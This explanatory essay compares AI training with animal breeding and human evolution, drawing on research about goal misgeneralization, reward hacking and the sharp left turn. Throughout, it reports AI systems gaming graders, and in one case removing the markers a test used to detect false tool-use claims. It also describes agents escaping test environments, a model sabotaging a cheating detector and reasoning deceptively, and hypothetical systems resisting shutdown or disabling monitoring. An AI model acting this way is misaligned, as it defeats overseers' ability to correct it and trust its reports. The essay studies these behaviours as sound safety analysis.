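The farmer who compares individual records has the right goal and measures eggs accurately, but leaves out the eggs that each hen stops others from laying. AI developers could make the same mistake by scoring each system only on the tasks it completes when many systems share computers or work with the same people. A system that finished faster by slowing down the others would score well, even though the total amount of useful work fell.

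Scoring the whole group removes that error but not every error like it. Muir's hens had to live peacefully with their cage-mates, but the criterion did not cover their treatment of hens in other cages. A team of AI systems with a shared score might similarly learn to cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

### The argument from breeding

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, which he considered a weak one because developers can shape the training deliberately. He argued that if someone had bred people for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully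 at every stage, he thought it might break down only at a level of ability far beyond ours. He called the conclusion tentative.

Breeders choose the animals' surroundings as well as the criterion for selection. A shepherd who wants calm sheepdogs can test them among sheep, and developers likewise choose the tasks and conversations on which they train a system. A language model can be a success without trying to maximise its training score in every conceivable setting, just as a guide dog can be a success without having puppies. The model's developers wanted it to behave well, and the score was only a means to that.

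In some ways AI developers have more control than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight. A breeder also cannot give a dog the idea of "what a good companion would do", which a language model can explain at length.

But this control helps only as far as the selection criterion captures what people want. Breeders gave bulldogs and pugs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Even friendliness doesn't cover everything people want. A dog with superhuman abilities that loved its owner as dogs do might never let him leave the house, because he would be safer indoors and the dog would miss him.

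Christiano's argument is strongest as a reply to the claim that selection can't produce a reliable disposition. The foxes show that a breeder who selects only for one disposition can produce it quickly if the animals already vary in the right way. They don't show how to find a criterion for something as complicated as good judgement about human interests, which a monthly test of how an animal reacts to offered food wouldn't reveal.

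### Competition and domestication

Breeding also requires someone to remain in charge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will weaken human control. AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier ones and spread at different rates, so natural selection can act on them. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that fear falling behind to adopt systems that do more with less supervision. He thinks systems that are good at getting themselves adopted and kept running will become more common, even if nobody wants this and even if they do it, when necessary, by deceiving people or gaining power. He calls such systems selfish because they spread at the expense of others, including people.

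Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more people direct it with foresight, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness found in wild animals. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people select for traits such as docility and obedience. Competition between developers doesn't by itself make systems selfish, because customers may also prefer obedient ones. Farmers have competed for centuries without producing cows that fight them for control of the farm. They agree with Hendrycks about one case, AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision.

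Muir's work on hens complicates their answer. Poultry breeders fully controlled which birds reproduced, yet choosing the best layers favoured birds that harmed their neighbours. AI systems could likewise become selfish under human supervision if buyers rewarded results and overlooked how the systems got them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model the dispute mathematically. Each AI system in their model can spend some of its resources helping people or all of them copying itself. If helpful systems make people richer, selfish ones may benefit just as much, so the benefit alone doesn't make helpfulness spread. But systems that share software and computers may fail together. If people work harder to restart the helpful ones, helpfulness can spread because it protects a family of systems against such failures.

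This works only if people can tell which systems are helpful, and if AI systems can't easily restart themselves. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions may weaken over time, as AI systems become more self-sufficient and people leave the effort of judging them to others. When people judge imperfectly, harsher penalties for selfish systems can favour systems that only appear helpful or that escape control.

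### A model with two goals

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how selection affects behaviour in a lineage, meaning a population of copies of one AI agent. Each copy chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and it cannot do both. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the other copies produce none.

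Suppose the task is rewarded in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. A lineage that does so grows as fast as possible until the first generation that rewards conduct, then loses every copy at once. On average this happens in the fifth generation. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

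log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.8, so the copies are best divided in proportion to how often each action is rewarded. With m = 2, a lineage of 100 copies would fare as follows over ten generations, eight of which reward the task.

| Share choosing the task | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 687 |
| 95% | 170 |
| 100% | 0 |

A copy in the most successful lineage is rewarded only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that always chooses the task. But training that rewards only the task will favour the lineage in the last row, because it grows fastest as long as conduct never matters. Developers therefore cannot tell from a perfect record in such training whether the lineage would survive elsewhere.

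The result depends on strong assumptions. The probabilities stay the same over time, and the agents' behaviour doesn't affect them. All copies face the same conditions in each generation, and the wrong choice leaves no copies. The lineage is so large that chance doesn't alter the share choosing each action. If each copy faced separate conditions, choosing the task every time would be best for the lineage too. If the conditions were shared in only half of the generations, the lineage would do best with 88 per cent of copies choosing the task.

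A lineage in this model can also survive while behaving badly. In the generations that reward conduct, 80 per cent of the copies in the most successful lineage break the rule. The result is more reassuring when agents can recognise a situation in which people never reward breaking the rule, because a lineage then does best if none of its copies break it there. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that matching what people reward is alignment only if people reward the right things.

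### How later training erodes good conduct

Brennan and colleagues also study a lineage that learns from experience. For each kind of situation, it counts how often each action has been rewarded, starting with one imaginary reward for each. It then chooses the task with probability

(1 + rewards for the task) / (2 + all rewards)

Suppose people have rewarded conduct 100 times in some situation and never rewarded the task. The chance of a violation is then 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Developers then train the system further with a program that checks only whether it completed the task. After n more encounters with that situation, the chance is (1 + n)/(102 + n), which reaches one half when n is 100.

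Violations begin much sooner. The next table shows how many encounters pass before the lineage usually breaks the rule, and how many before an evaluator who checks one copy each time has probably seen a violation.

| Earlier rewards for conduct | Encounters until violations are the norm | Encounters until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

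With a hundred times as much good experience, the overall habit lasts a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long to occur. If 100 copies work at once and the evaluator checks them all, the 37 encounters in the last row fall to about 4.

A learner that gives more weight to recent events is even more fragile. If each encounter moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, seven encounters that reward the opposite behaviour are enough to outweigh any amount of earlier training. Good conduct lasts only if the system keeps returning to settings that reward it.

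Developers might instead build in an absolute ban, which later training can't wear away. But if the ban is a mistake, the system can't learn that. In the model, if people want the forbidden action 5 per cent of the time, a lineage that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

Counting is much simpler than what a neural network does, so Brennan and colleagues also trained small networks in a simulated environment. Some learned by reinforcement to repeat whichever of their own actions had been rewarded. In situations where people never rewarded breaking the rule, these networks always obeyed it as long as the value of the task stayed within the training range. When the researchers raised the value to twice the training maximum, the networks broke the rule with a probability of 69 or 83 per cent, depending on whether they had kept training on old examples. Networks that learned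 to predict which action people would reward broke it only 8 or 9 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms may not operate in real language models, but the test is easy to repeat on other systems by holding the seriousness of a violation fixed, raising the reward for it, and checking whether the system breaks the rule.

### What a fox could not do

A fox can't know that it is taking a test or what happens to the foxes that fail. If it approaches the experimenter wagging its tail, it probably does so because it likes people. An AI system may know a good deal about its own training, so it could also behave well in order to pass the test. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

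Suppose some foxes could understand the test and pretend to be friendly. There are ten friendly foxes for every pretender, and the offspring of each type are always the same type as their parents. Friendly foxes pass only half the time because they are sometimes tired or frightened, while pretenders always pass. The ratio of pretenders to friendly foxes then doubles with each round of selection, so after four rounds there are sixteen pretenders for every ten friendly foxes. A stricter test would make this worse if it failed more friendly foxes but no pretenders. The breeder would need different evidence, such as how the foxes behaved when they thought nobody was watching.

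Breeders have also always been more capable than their animals. Several of Trut's tame foxes escaped for days, but all of them came back, probably because they couldn't have survived in the wild. If Belyaev had made a mistake, he could have stopped breeding from those animals, and no fox could have prevented him. Sheepdogs outrun shepherds and guard dogs can overpower their owners, but neither can plan how to thwart the people who decide which dogs breed.

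Christiano's version of the argument has a partial answer, in which the smartest friendly members of each generation help select the next. That way, no judge has to assess a system far more capable than itself. But this depends on each generation being only slightly more capable than the last, and on the early judges being as friendly as they seem. If a system that only pretends to be friendly is selected, it will help select the next generation.

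## Human culture and the sudden growth of human abilities

If each generation of AI systems is only slightly more capable than the last, developers have time to check each one before it helps to judge the next. Human history is the main reason to doubt that abilities will grow so evenly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, in which people build on what earlier generations worked out, to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then people had begun to make tools from several parts, such as stone-tipped spears. That was 30,000 to 5,000 generations ago, at 25 years to a generation, whereas farming is fewer than 500 generations old and the steam engine about a dozen. Human genes changed far too little in that time to explain the difference between a spear and a steam engine.

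### The sharp left turn

Soares models the "sharp left turn" he expects in AI on this history. He thinks a team will eventually build a system that reasons well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

To show how good behaviour could fail at the same moment, he imagines a company that trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to let characters representing the operators remove them from play. They also answer moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. What it learned about thinking accurately still works, but it starts to resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from achieving whatever goal it has.

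The argument holds even if AI systems can't redesign themselves. People can't rewrite their own brains, as Soares points out, yet with machines they fly higher and carry more than any other animal. Their options grew much faster than natural selection could adjust their motives.

### Pope's explanation

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped, but he blames a peculiarity of evolution that AI training doesn't share. His argument runs as follows:

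1. Brains learn far faster than natural selection changes genes, but in most species that learning dies with the animal.
2. Human culture lets some of it survive.
3. Progress therefore speeds up enormously, even if individual brains are hardly better than before.
4. AI developers don't throw learning away in this manner, so AI has no similar jump in store.

To estimate the speed-up, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain therefore makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

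The estimate is a product of three numbers:

speed of culture relative to genes = U × s × v

Here U is the number of brain updates per generation, s is the share of learning that lasts, and v is the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection. Pope in effect sets v at 1, which he considers cautious because a brain probably learns more from each update. All three numbers are guesses, but s and v are the least certain. The table shows how much the result changes as s and v vary, with U fixed at 1.26 billion.

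| Share of learning that lasts | Speed-up if a brain update is worth one generation of selection | Speed-up if it is worth a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,600,000 | 12,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 | 0.01 |

Information theory provides a rough check on v. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about a billion bits by middle age, or roughly one bit for each of Pope's updates. The physicist David MacKay calculated that selection can add only about one bit per generation to a population that relies on mutation alone, but about √G bits with sexual reproduction, where G is the size of the genome in bits. If 100 million bits of the human genome matter, the limit is about 10,000 bits per generation. That would make v about 1/10,000 and reduce the speed-up from 126,000 to 13. The speed-up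 would be larger if many people contributed different discoveries. Culture is probably faster than genes, but the factor is unknown and could be as low as ten or as high as ten million.

The last step of the argument is about how developers use their computing power. They could imitate evolution by running millions of small training runs, deleting each trained system and keeping only a slight change to the starting design. This would be very wasteful, so they put most of their effort into one large run, and what the system learns stays in its weights. They do usually train a new model from scratch, but Pope notes that each one uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so saving what they learned would add little.

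Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities. He says that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose goals had nothing to do with theirs, give it billions of times more computing than the process that shaped it used, and then leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a problem other carmakers can avoid by not using landmines.

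### How other animals pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that other animals don't lose everything they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, for example, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. If passing on learning were both easy and hugely valuable, he would expect it to have evolved long before humans appeared.

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas vary, spread and compete across many brains. He imagines a world where reciting one exact string of 128 bits gives the speaker magical powers. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on such strings for a long time before anyone found the right one. The jump in abilities would then have come without warning, and nobody could have predicted it by measuring how much parents taught their young. He claims only that we understand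 the human case too poorly to rule this out.

Experiments support his claim about animals. At a sanctuary in Zambia, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released food if one of them fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successful attempts.

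Even insects can learn behaviour from one another that they don't discover on their own. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that bees could open only by pushing a blue tab, which gave no reward, and then a red one. Untrained colonies never opened it, although one had 24 days to try. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the blue tab. But 5 of the 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

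In these experiments, people supplied the invention and the animals passed it on once or twice, which falls far short of building on it for generations. Field studies come a little closer. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over several generations their spring migration grew longer and they became better at reaching the higher pastures. The same review reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years.

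Sceptics set a higher standard for cumulative culture. They require that individuals introduce variations through their interactions, that others learn these socially, that performance improves, and that the process repeats over generations. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, few animal examples meet all four, and researchers still dispute whether any animal has cumulative culture.

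The chimpanzees' stone hammers are some evidence against Pope's arithmetic. If one part in a million of what chimpanzees learn outlives them, the formula implies that their culture advances about 1,000 times as fast as their genes. Their last 4,000 years of culture should then have produced as much change as 4 million years of genetic evolution, which is more than we see.

One possible answer is that s should count only learning that adds to what earlier generations knew, and that this is close to zero in chimpanzees. A reader of Kulveit's reply suggested much the same, saying that animals pass on skills without improving them step by step. The arithmetic would then work, but the explanation would change. Humans would owe their success to whatever lets them keep improving on what earlier generations pass on, and it would matter less that learning survives at all.

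Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that open-endedness sets human culture apart. They argue that animals also have faithful copying and cumulative change, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. For example, humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024).

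Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, applies the same point to AI. He argues that progress needs three things: ideas must arise and spread, someone must select the good ones, and later ideas must build on these without limit. Pope mainly discusses the spread of ideas, at which language models already excel. But the public models available when Byrnes wrote could hardly select ideas and build on them in a lasting way. Kulveit gives the example of GPT-4, a language model from 2023: if a user explains something new to it and then opens a fresh conversation, the model does not retain the explanation. AI may therefore also have had a bottleneck, and removing it could cause a jump like the human one.

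### What one example is worth

Even if Pope is right about the cause, the human case may still be evidence about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asks us to imagine a history in which human abilities grew steadily for millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness. That history would surely make us less worried about AI. If so, our actual history should make us at least a little more worried.

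His point holds unless we are certain of Pope's explanation. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI abilities will jump suddenly, and that the sudden growth of human abilities would be twice as likely if minds tend to develop in jumps as if they don't. Taken at face value, the human case would raise her estimate to 33 per cent. If she is also 70 per cent sure that Pope's explanation makes the human case irrelevant, her estimate should be about 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 33 = 24 per cent. That is an increase of about four percentage points, much less than the argument for a sharp left turn requires.

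Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope asks for too close a match between evolution and AI training. A learner could escape its supervisor's control without having billions of times more computing power than the supervisor, as long as it is better at the things that matter. He adds that if the maker of the world's best cars did fit landmines as hubcaps, we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers.

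### AI systems that improve AI systems

Pope named two ways AI could still advance very fast. AI systems could do AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, or they could seek out new training data, such as by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thought developers could study the risks using existing systems. Mowshowitz saw less of a difference between these routes and human culture, because people who work out how to teach other people are doing much the same thing.

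Researchers have since built simple versions of such loops. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the versions that do well. Its developers reported that its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. AIDE², a research agent from 2026, also repeatedly rewrites its own code. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent by speeding up a calculation used in training.

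In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, sharing partial findings and building on the promising ones. They then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If this account is accurate, the agents were generating ideas, selecting among them and building on the results, at least within a single project.

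Such examples may not amount to a runaway loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the software around a language model but left the model itself unchanged, and a saving of 1 per cent doesn't speed up the next round of research by much. These systems also had an automatic way to tell success from failure, such as a test, a timer or a proof checker. Byrnes points out that no such checker exists for economics, law or military strategy, where people have to judge whether an idea makes sense.

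Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how current ones affect programmers' speed, but it is a good reason to want outside measurements.

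The work that AI can't do also limits the loop. If AI does 80 per cent of a research project's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project runs five times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, it runs 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, so a modest speed-up now doesn't rule out a large one soon. Limited computing power and slow experiments might still hold research back.

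### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts by natural selection, by inherited learning and by directing its own search. They use the kind of lineage described earlier, which grows fastest in the long run if its copies divide between two actions in proportion to how often each is rewarded. If action A is rewarded with probability p and a share f of the copies chooses it, the growth lost per generation is

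p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their example, p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One copy in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with f = 0.6, while the rest still have f = 0.4 and lose about 8 per cent of growth per generation.

Under Darwinian adaptation, each lineage keeps its behaviour, and the rare, better-adapted one has to take over. Lamarckian adaptation is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In this case, the larger lineage closes a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour in each generation, and its descendants inherit the improvement, much as people inherit culture. In agent-directed adaptation, the agent first decides how many variants of itself to create, and each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which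 then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

| Way of adapting | Generations until the loss falls to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow because the good behaviour starts out rare. If only one copy in 100 million had it at the start, it would need about 114 more generations to take over, while the other two methods would take about as long as before. Lo and Zhao prove that the order in the table holds in the long run if learning is effective enough, which in this example means closing at least 8 per cent of the gap per generation. The figures depend on the chosen settings, and the model assumes that every attempt at improvement goes in the right direction.

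They then drop that assumption and give the evaluator the wrong target. Suppose it scores f = 0.7 highest when the best value is still 0.6. An agent that tries one variant per generation starts at 0.4, reaches 0.6 after about three generations and then overshoots. The evaluator's scores rise steadily throughout, even as the real results get worse. The agent ends up permanently losing about 2 per cent of growth per generation, and trying more variants only makes this happen sooner.

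Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because the lineage with f = 0.6 actually grows faster. But if that lineage starts as one copy in 10,000, it needs about 400 generations to make up half the population. With a smaller error, where the evaluator favours 0.61, it needs about 44,000 generations. The correction also depends on a sound lineage still existing and on people using real results to choose which systems to keep.

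The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a real example of a faulty evaluator. Its developers were trying to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect such claims.

### Whether good behaviour has kept up

Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and has only now come back. She would find that people still like sweet food, but also take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and explore imaginary worlds on screens. She would certainly be surprised, but whether she would be pleased depends on what she wanted. Byrnes links this thought experiment to Soares's argument that nothing corrects goals the way experiments correct beliefs.

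Beren Millidge is more hopeful, because people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still oppose making one. An AI system that had learned human preferences might likewise apply them to abilities it acquired later.

The record in AI is mixed. In 2023 Pope listed eight methods for shaping or checking AI behaviour and eleven recent advances in ability, and predicted that almost any of the methods would work with almost any of the advances after some ordinary engineering. This has held up fairly well, as developers still use human feedback and written principles on far more capable systems, which mostly do as users ask. But some recent agents have also broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, which the systems of 2023 could hardly have done.

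This record counts against the idea that good behaviour collapses as soon as abilities grow, but Soares expected training to look successful until a system became far more general. He admits that his view has the "inconvenient property" that sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. Mowshowitz thinks that success at one level of ability is weak evidence of success at much higher levels. Pope suggests applying an advance in ability and measuring whether a safety method becomes less effective. This test can at least be repeated at each new level.

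Developers also have an advantage over Ev, who was away for 100,000 years. They can watch what their systems do and step in, provided they check real results often enough. In the example with the faulty evaluator, a developer who checked results every generation would see the agent improve for about three generations and then get worse. A developer who checked only every tenth generation would find the agent better than at the start and might never learn that it had been even better earlier.

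## AI systems trained by reinforcement: what they learned to pursue

Researchers can find out what an AI system pursues more directly than biologists can with people. They can train the system in one environment, then change a single feature of that environment and see what the system does.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind is now old, and its agents were tiny by today's standards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

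The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable to find out which. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. A second network, which predicts during training how much reward is coming, gave its highest predictions when the agent stood just short of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same reward had produced different proxies in two parts of the system.

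Counting coins alone could have hidden the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of new ones. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, its score could be mistaken for a sign of moderate interest in coins. When the researchers watched the trained agent play, it ran straight past them.

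Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. Agents got a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of keys that the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

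This result closely resembles the human taste for sugar and fat, and Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison themselves.

### What a reward can't tell apart

Suppose one agent always goes to the coin and another always runs to the end of the level, and neither dies on the way. When the coin is in a random place, the runner happens to touch it 55 per cent of the time. The table shows each agent's average reward, depending on how many training levels have a randomly placed coin. The figures in the last column apply if training copies agents in proportion to their rewards and coin-seekers start as one agent in 1,000.

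| Training levels with a random coin | Coin-seeker's average reward | Runner's average reward | Rounds until coin-seekers are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | never |
| 2% | 10 | 9.91 | about 760 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.55 | 150 |
| All | 10 | 5.50 | 12 |

In the first row, no amount of training favours the coin-seeker. In the second row, the difference in reward is less than 1 per cent, but it adds up. Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of copying many agents, but it also needs a difference in score.

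The real agents improved in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, and adding more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Agents trained this way coped with coins anywhere in the level, so training didn't have to cover every position. In another maze, agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using that location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

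When two goals earn the same reward, the goal an agent pursues depends on which one its network learns more easily. In one maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in the training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Human evolution before contraception resembles the first row of the table, because wanting sex and wanting children led to about the same number of births. Developers can add unusual cases, as Pope suggested, if they know what to vary. For example, moving the yellow line around the maze would never have revealed that the agent was pursuing the line's colour.

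### Whether a system comes to want reward

The runners also weren't pursuing reward for its own sake. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we should usually expect this. In his view, a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and a system will come to pursue reward itself only if thoughts about reward were among them.

Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. Just before each reward, the robot is dealing with litter and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to spot litter and carry it away. Once the robot learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner doubts it would, because its training has never strengthened any plan to press buttons. If the robot wants clean streets, it also has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might gradually make the robot care about buttons instead.

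Turner rejects the common objection that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as running to the right. He also cites the pessimists' own example, that evolution selected for fitness but people don't want it. He concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe for a system to maximise, and ask which motives a given reward will strengthen.

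Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. Pretraining text includes discussion of reward, so a language model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. Critics add that training can produce a network that runs its own learning process, and that this inner process might aim at reward even if the outer training process doesn't require it.

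Reward hacking doesn't show whether a model has learned to pursue reward itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem may be pursuing the score, or it may only have a habit of making tests pass. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of cheating and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. A more direct test would make a system choose between finishing a task and getting the reward.

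### Motives that would survive selection

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which starts with the behaviour that training favours and works back to the motives that could cause it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three main kinds of AI with such motives. Fitness-seekers want to remain influential after training, or want something closely tied to that, such as reward. Schemers, also discussed in Carlsmith's work, want influence as a means to some other goal. Kludges have a collection of separate motives that happened to work well in training.

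Suppose three coding assistants have learned to cheat on a badly designed test. Their developers can't tell them apart by their scores. The developers then mistakenly give each one control of the computer that does the scoring.

| Kind of motive | Why it cheated in training | What it might do with the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | To get a high score | Give itself the highest possible score |
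| Schemer | To be chosen for use and gain power later | Disable the developers' monitoring |
| Kludge | Out of a habit of making tests pass | Carry on with its usual work |

The post argues that developers who see a system cheat should try to find out why. A more capable fitness-seeker could find new and drastic ways to achieve its goal, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from anything in its training.

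Most people are kludges by this definition. They want food, company, status and often children, in proportions that vary from person to person. The post points out that these differences affect behaviour far more in the modern world, where a curious person can become a researcher and a risk-taker can start a company.

The model shows which motives are compatible with good scores, but not how likely each one is. A capable system may also reflect on its motives and change them, which the post acknowledges it leaves out even though this may matter more than selection. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and according to the post, the same is likely to be true of AI systems once they can remember more and learn from one another. A developer who knew exactly what training had rewarded might then still be wrong about what the systems wanted a year later.

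### The goblins

Developers have traced at least one odd habit in a large language model to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often.

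ChatGPT let users choose its personality, and one option was called Nerdy. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI had used a special reward to encourage the personality's playful style. In 76 per cent of the datasets the company examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

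The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse by using some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to discourage these mentions.

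A reward for playfulness also favoured goblins, much as male jewel beetles' attraction to brown, shiny females also drew them to beer bottles. The habit then spread as models learned from earlier models' answers, a process that has no parallel in genetic evolution and is more like culture.

OpenAI took months to find the cause, even though the word "goblin" is easy to search for. A tendency to agree with users slightly too often would be harder to notice and trace. However, while nobody can remove a faulty reward for a beetle, OpenAI did find and remove the one in its training.

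### Learning to cheat

Rewarding a system for cheating can change much more than how often it cheats, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to fool coding tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the tricks would work.

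The model learned to cheat at programming, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to behave badly in unrelated tests, though nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time. In that reasoning, it would claim to want one thing but plan to give a reassuring answer. When they asked it to help write code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

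The researchers next tried ordinary safety training with human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversations like those in the safety training, but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks with tools. This looks like the coin experiment, because behaving well everywhere would have earned the same reward as behaving well only in conversations.

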